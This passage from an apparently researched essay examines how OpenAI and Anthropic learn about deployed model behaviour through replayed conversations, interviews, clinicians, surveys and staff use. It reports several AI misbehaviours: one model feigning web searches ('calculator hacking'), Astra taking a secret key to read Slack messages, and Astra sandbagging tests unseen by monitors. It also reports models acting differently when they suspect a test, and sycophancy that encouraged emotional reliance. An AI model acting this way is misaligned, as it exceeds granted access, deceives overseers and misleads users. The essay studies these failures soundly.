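| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, but not that responses encouraging a harmful dependence on the chatbot would become more than twice as common. Those responses don't count towards the 92% figure, which covers only the nine kinds of harmful content that the older test also measured. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest prediction errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, not to changes in what users asked. Engineers can probably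 fix many of those differences.

Overall, the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's behaviour about as well as the assumption that it would behave just like its predecessor did. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. It was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI reasonably argues that these kinds matter most, but a forecast of no change is bound to do badly where rates changed.

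Calculator hacking is the main example of a new problem that replaying can reveal. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. According to what appears to be an OpenAI post, quoted by the forum user Jayjader, a training bug caused this by rewarding superficial use of the web tool. OpenAI released the model before anyone ran the simulation on it, but a later trial showed that the automatic search would have found the problem before release. Nobody could have found it by reading the original conversations, because the older model in them did not do it. However, this is one success with a fairly common behaviour, and Williams and colleagues treat it as only limited evidence that the search would find other problems.

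OpenAI does not expect the method to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Even at that rate, a failure would occur 500 times in every 100 million messages. The threshold was higher for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to track. When Williams and colleagues searched for these after GPT-5.4's release, they could rule out only those that occurred at least once in about 35,000 responses, and only by assuming that the search would detect any kind that appeared ten times.

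Replaying also helps because models often recognise ordinary tests and may behave better in them. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of traditional tests.

That advantage had shrunk by September 2026, when OpenAI used the method on a newer model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes replaying 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for its predecessor. In one case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. But Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the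 original ones. Flags fell by about as much when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model had mentioned a test, so this awareness probably does not explain the fall.

### What a replay leaves out

The ChatGPT study excluded business accounts, software that other companies build on OpenAI's models, conversations with attached files, temporary chats, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data. It would therefore miss a nurse's conversations with a hospital's own chatbot, even if the chatbot ran on an OpenAI model, and a temporary chat that someone chose because the subject was embarrassing. The study cannot show whether these conversations go wrong more often than the ones it included.

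The simulation also replays only one response. The user never replies to the new model, so the graders cannot observe how a person changes after months of using it. Early trials with longer replays did not improve the forecasts, but they still could not reproduce a real user's life between conversations.

Even a perfect forecast would predict only the model's behaviour, not its effects on people. A response that encourages dependence may isolate one reader but not affect another. The forecasts fall between design decisions and harm on the outcome ladder. They can inform design decisions, and OpenAI says it has used them when developing and releasing models, but it gives no example of a release that it delayed or changed because of a forecast.

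### Patterns in conversations and interviews by Claude

Anthropic studies how people use its model, Claude, by continuously sampling conversations and using software to sort them into categories, in a way meant to protect users' privacy. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that the personal share of conversations rises from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people ask less about business letters and slides and more about emotional support, medical issues and investments. Requests for sleep advice peak at around 5 a.m.

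These facts could help an alignment team choose what to test. A team that sampled conversations only from office hours would see too few in which a bad answer might hurt someone personally. The categories show what people asked for, but not whether the advice on sleep worked or anyone followed the advice on investments.

Anthropic (2025) says it began interviewing people because its analysis of conversations could not show how they used Claude's answers afterwards or how they felt about them. It built a version of Claude to conduct the interviews and tried it on 1,250 professionals for 10 to 15 minutes each. About 65% of them described AI's main role in their work as collaboration, but only 47% of the tasks in recorded conversations with Claude looked collaborative. This gap may exist because people overstate their own part in the work, edit Claude's drafts after the recorded chat ends, or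 use other companies' models for different tasks.

In December 2025, Anthropic ran a much larger round of interviews, with 80,508 users in 159 countries over one week. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports the results. Some of the answers include information that a conversation log omits. A user in South Korea who had fallen out with a friend confided in Claude instead of talking to the friend, and lost the friendship. An American said Claude had reinforced a mistaken view of their family's faults and should have been more critical. In a log, both might look like supportive conversations with a satisfied user.

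The friend and the family were affected by conversations they took no part in. Anthropic learned of them only because two users later regretted what they had done. A user who still blamed their family would have described the same conversations as helpful. Teachers also see effects from outside the chat. They were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average interviewee to have seen AI weaken people's thinking, presumably in their students, which a log of a student's finished essay could not show.

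The interviews have different limitations. Every participant had a Claude account and had found Claude useful enough to keep using, and the interviewer asked about hopes before fears. Claude also conducted the interviews, sorted the answers and picked out quotations, so one bias in Claude could affect all three steps. Researchers then read what Claude had selected, so their exposure to users was mediated, although they saw more of the users' own words than a table of categories would show.

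In April 2026, Anthropic began a survey that it could link to the same people's use of Claude. About 9,700 respondents had used Claude often enough to be included. About 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. Linking the two sources is an improvement because researchers can compare what people report with how they use Claude. But the survey was about jobs and the economy, and the analysis left out infrequent users, including people who had tried Claude and given up.

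Anthropic published the 1,250 interviews as research on societal impacts, and its user research team helped plan them. Anthropic released the transcripts with the participants' consent, so an alignment researcher could read them, much as a developer reads a usability report. The researcher might then act on what they read, depending on whether they had the time and a reason to.

### Clinicians, the public and customers' offices

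Some failures are hard to judge without expertise. For example, a response to someone who hears voices may sound kind and still strengthen a delusion. OpenAI said in October 2025 that more than 170 mental health clinicians had helped it write good responses to difficult messages and rate its models' responses. The clinicians agreed with one another about 71–77% of the time, so even experts often differ over what a safe response is.

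Clinicians know things that labs could not learn from logs or typical users, such as which early signs of mania a chatbot should notice. But their knowledge comes from patients who reached a clinic. Someone who talks to ChatGPT every night because they cannot face a clinic may behave differently, and the clinicians read that person's words without the person present. Medical device makers had a similar problem when they asked surgeons about products for patients.

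OpenAI's 2026 tests go further by letting the conversation develop. For Astra, another model played a distressed user through a long exchange, and graders checked each of Astra's responses instead of only the last. Astra did better than its predecessor on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. These tests can catch a model that starts responding badly after twenty messages, which replaying a single response would miss. But because the user is simulated, the tests depend on how well their designers understand people in distress.

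Labs have also asked the public how models should behave. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with its Model Spec, which sets out how it wants its models to act. It changed some of the passages where people disagreed with it, but not others. This is consultation in Arnstein's sense, because OpenAI chose which objections to accept. Unlike many consultations, though, it led to changes in a document that OpenAI uses in training.

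In a survey of Americans by Anthropic, only 15% said they trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, which suggests why people might want more than that. Surveys like this can reach people who never use a chatbot, but their questions have to be general. For example, someone can say that models should be honest without being able to foresee how an honest answer about a diagnosis would affect them.

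OpenAI and Anthropic employ engineers to help business customers use the models, sometimes in the customers' offices. This work is the closest equivalent to a ward visit. The engineers can see things that chat logs would not include, such as a clerk pasting a model's answer straight into a letter, or staff no longer checking its sums.

However, these engineers have a different job from an alignment team. A customer is paying them to make the product work, so they may give less attention to a risk to the customer's own clients than to slow responses from the product. The customer also chooses whom they meet, much as sales staff choose which hospitals a device engineer may visit. Their observations help an alignment researcher only if someone writes them down and sends them on, or if the researcher visits the customer with them.

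### The update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, despite having several of these signals about it. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It praised bad ideas and encouraged angry or impulsive people to act on their feelings. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the release.

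According to the account OpenAI published that May, the evidence before release was mixed. The standard tests looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the update in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concern was mainly about its tone, and nobody formally reported sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the tests and the trial and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

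OpenAI had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks this signal, combined with other changes, weakened an existing signal that had limited sycophancy. The trial could not correct the mistake because it too measured whether people liked the answers.

The buttons gave users real influence over the model but little say in its design. A person who rates a flattering answer is judging only that answer, and nobody has asked them whether they want a chatbot that flatters everybody. If a group of users had met for two days, as the patients in Quebec did, they might have liked the same answers and still voted against having the chatbot flatter everybody.

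The episode suggests that decision-makers give a precise number more weight than a vague concern. Had someone turned "slightly off" into a test for flattery, they could have weighed its result against the trial's. The episode is weaker evidence that direct experience is more reliable than data. The testers were right, but testers may often feel that something is slightly off about a new model, and OpenAI does not say in its account how many such warnings came before releases that went well. They were also using the model as testers, not as ordinary users.

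OpenAI said it would change its release process in several ways:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or a bad personality, could block a release even when the numbers looked good.
- Spot checks by people who talk to the model would carry more weight.
- Some users could volunteer to try a model before its release.
- Tests for sycophancy would become part of the process.

The first change matters most, because it gives the testers' judgment some authority. OpenAI kept learning from users' preferences, with good reason, since they also reveal when an answer is useless. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published about three months later, describes a component that chooses which model answers each question. OpenAI continuously trains this component on how often users prefer a response and when they switch models, but also on whether answers are correct.

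Deployment Simulation might have helped with GPT-4o, but only if someone had been looking for the right kind of misbehaviour. The 20 kinds that Williams and colleagues tracked include reinforcing delusions and encouraging emotional reliance, but not flattery in general, which OpenAI can test for separately.

### Why lab staff know coding best

Alignment researchers do have some direct exposure, because they use the models in their own work, much of which is programming. For one experiment, Williams and colleagues had access to about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, and those came from only part of the staff's traffic. A researcher whose coding assistant deletes the wrong file sees the failure firsthand and has a strong reason to want it fixed.

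OpenAI monitors customers' use of Astra with a system modelled on one it first used on its own staff's sessions, and the company says its internal experience shaped the safeguards it released. This is one of the clearer links between direct exposure and a safety decision at a frontier lab, though the account is OpenAI's own and a serious security incident had also pushed the company to tighten its controls.

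Coding is a reasonable setting for engineers to know. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that a majority of the most common tasks people give Claude involve coding. But the ten most common tasks made up only 24% of conversations on its main chat service. In the June report, code and other technical work accounted for about a sixth of what Claude produced in its chat and office products, roughly half as much as explanations, guidance and other conversational answers.

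Even for coding, a researcher's experience differs from that of many users. One man Anthropic interviewed had run a butcher's shop for more than 20 years and had touched a computer two or three times before he started building a business with AI. An engineer at a lab can read the model's code, notice that it exposes customers' passwords, and ask for a correction, but the former butcher may not know to check for such problems. By the definition used for the pump engineer at a desk, the lab engineer is not using the product under the butcher's conditions.

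The skew affects the measurements as well. OpenAI's simulation for Astra covered coding by its own employees, and the company warns that it does not directly measure safety in outside use. These tasks are easier to simulate because OpenAI has the code the model was working on and can recreate the situation. It has no similar record of the home life of a teenager or a married couple seeking advice. If alignment teams put most effort into what they can experience and measure, coding agents will get safer faster than chatbots that give personal advice. That would be reasonable if agents posed the greater danger, but the fact that they are easier to study does not show that they do.

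### Facts, motivation and authority at a lab

Most of these channels supply facts. Few bring alignment researchers face to face with anyone, and hardly any let users decide something.

| Channel | Facts supplied | Contact that could motivate researchers | Users' say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed conversations | How often a new model will misbehave | None | None |
| Analysis of conversations | What people ask for, and when | None | None |
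| Interviews by Claude | Some of what happens after the chat | Quotations, but no meeting | They can comment |
| Clinicians | What a safe response looks like | With clinicians, not users | Clinicians advise |
| Public surveys | What people say they want | None | They can comment |
| Ratings in ChatGPT | Which answers people like | None | Influence on training, without discussion |
| Engineers at customers' offices | How a model fits into one workplace | Only for the engineers who go | Customers can complain or leave |
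| Staff's own use | How a model fails at staff's tasks | Strong, since staff suffer the failures | Only for staff |

Researchers may sometimes have better reasons to meet users than gathering facts. OpenAI could measure that emotional reliance had more than doubled with GPT-5.4 without anyone meeting a lonely person, but meeting one might change how high researchers rank the problem on a list that also includes calculator hacking. It might also help them define the problem, since the graders' definition covers responses that encourage dependence but not a user who becomes dependent on sensible ones. One student told Anthropic's interviewer, "I'd started telling Claude about things I couldn't even tell my partner." A grader could find nothing wrong with any of Claude's responses to that student, even though the partner had lost something by not being the one the student confided in.

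Research on software developers suggests that watching users and reading reports serve different purposes, since developers who watched users understood problems more richly, while those who read reports dealt with them more systematically. A few conversations with users and the people around them could suggest which problems to measure, and replaying a million conversations could then show how common those problems are. Visits alone would not work for measuring frequency. A researcher who watched each person send 50 messages would need to watch about 4,000 people, on average, to see one failure that occurs once in 200,000 messages.

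Privacy is a greater obstacle for a lab than for a pump company. A nurse can silence an alarm with an engineer in the room, but a student who could not confide in a partner would be unlikely to open up in front of a researcher. Interviewing people afterwards, with their consent, avoids this problem but depends on what they remember and who agrees to talk. It also leads them to expect action. If visits to hospital wards disappointed staff when nothing followed, interviews about dependence could disappoint users in the same way.

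A memorable meeting with one user could also distort a team's priorities. After meeting someone whose delusions a chatbot encouraged, an engineer might make the model so cautious that it refuses to discuss mental illness with anyone, including people who have nobody else to ask. The doctors who prescribed less warfarin after one patient bled made a similar mistake. Among the people Anthropic interviewed, 11.7% worried that AI was too restricted and 10.8% that it was too agreeable, so a researcher's impression of what users need could depend heavily on which of them the researcher met.

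Alignment teams also work on dangers that no present user has experienced. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on tests on purpose, Astra could do so without the monitors noticing. Users couldn't detect this either, and engineers wouldn't learn about it by visiting a hospital or a school. Only 6.7% of Anthropic's interviewees mentioned AI escaping human control or causing extinction, fewer than complained about too many restrictions. A team that set its priorities by what users mention would therefore neglect much of its job.

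This objection rules out replacing laboratory research with visits, but it is a weaker argument against visiting for a few days a year. It also applies to conversation data, which only show what current users do. Some future dangers may depend on ordinary habits that a visitor could already observe. If office workers approve every request from a coding agent because the requests interrupt them forty times a day, a safeguard that relies on human approval will be weak long before any model tries to exploit it.
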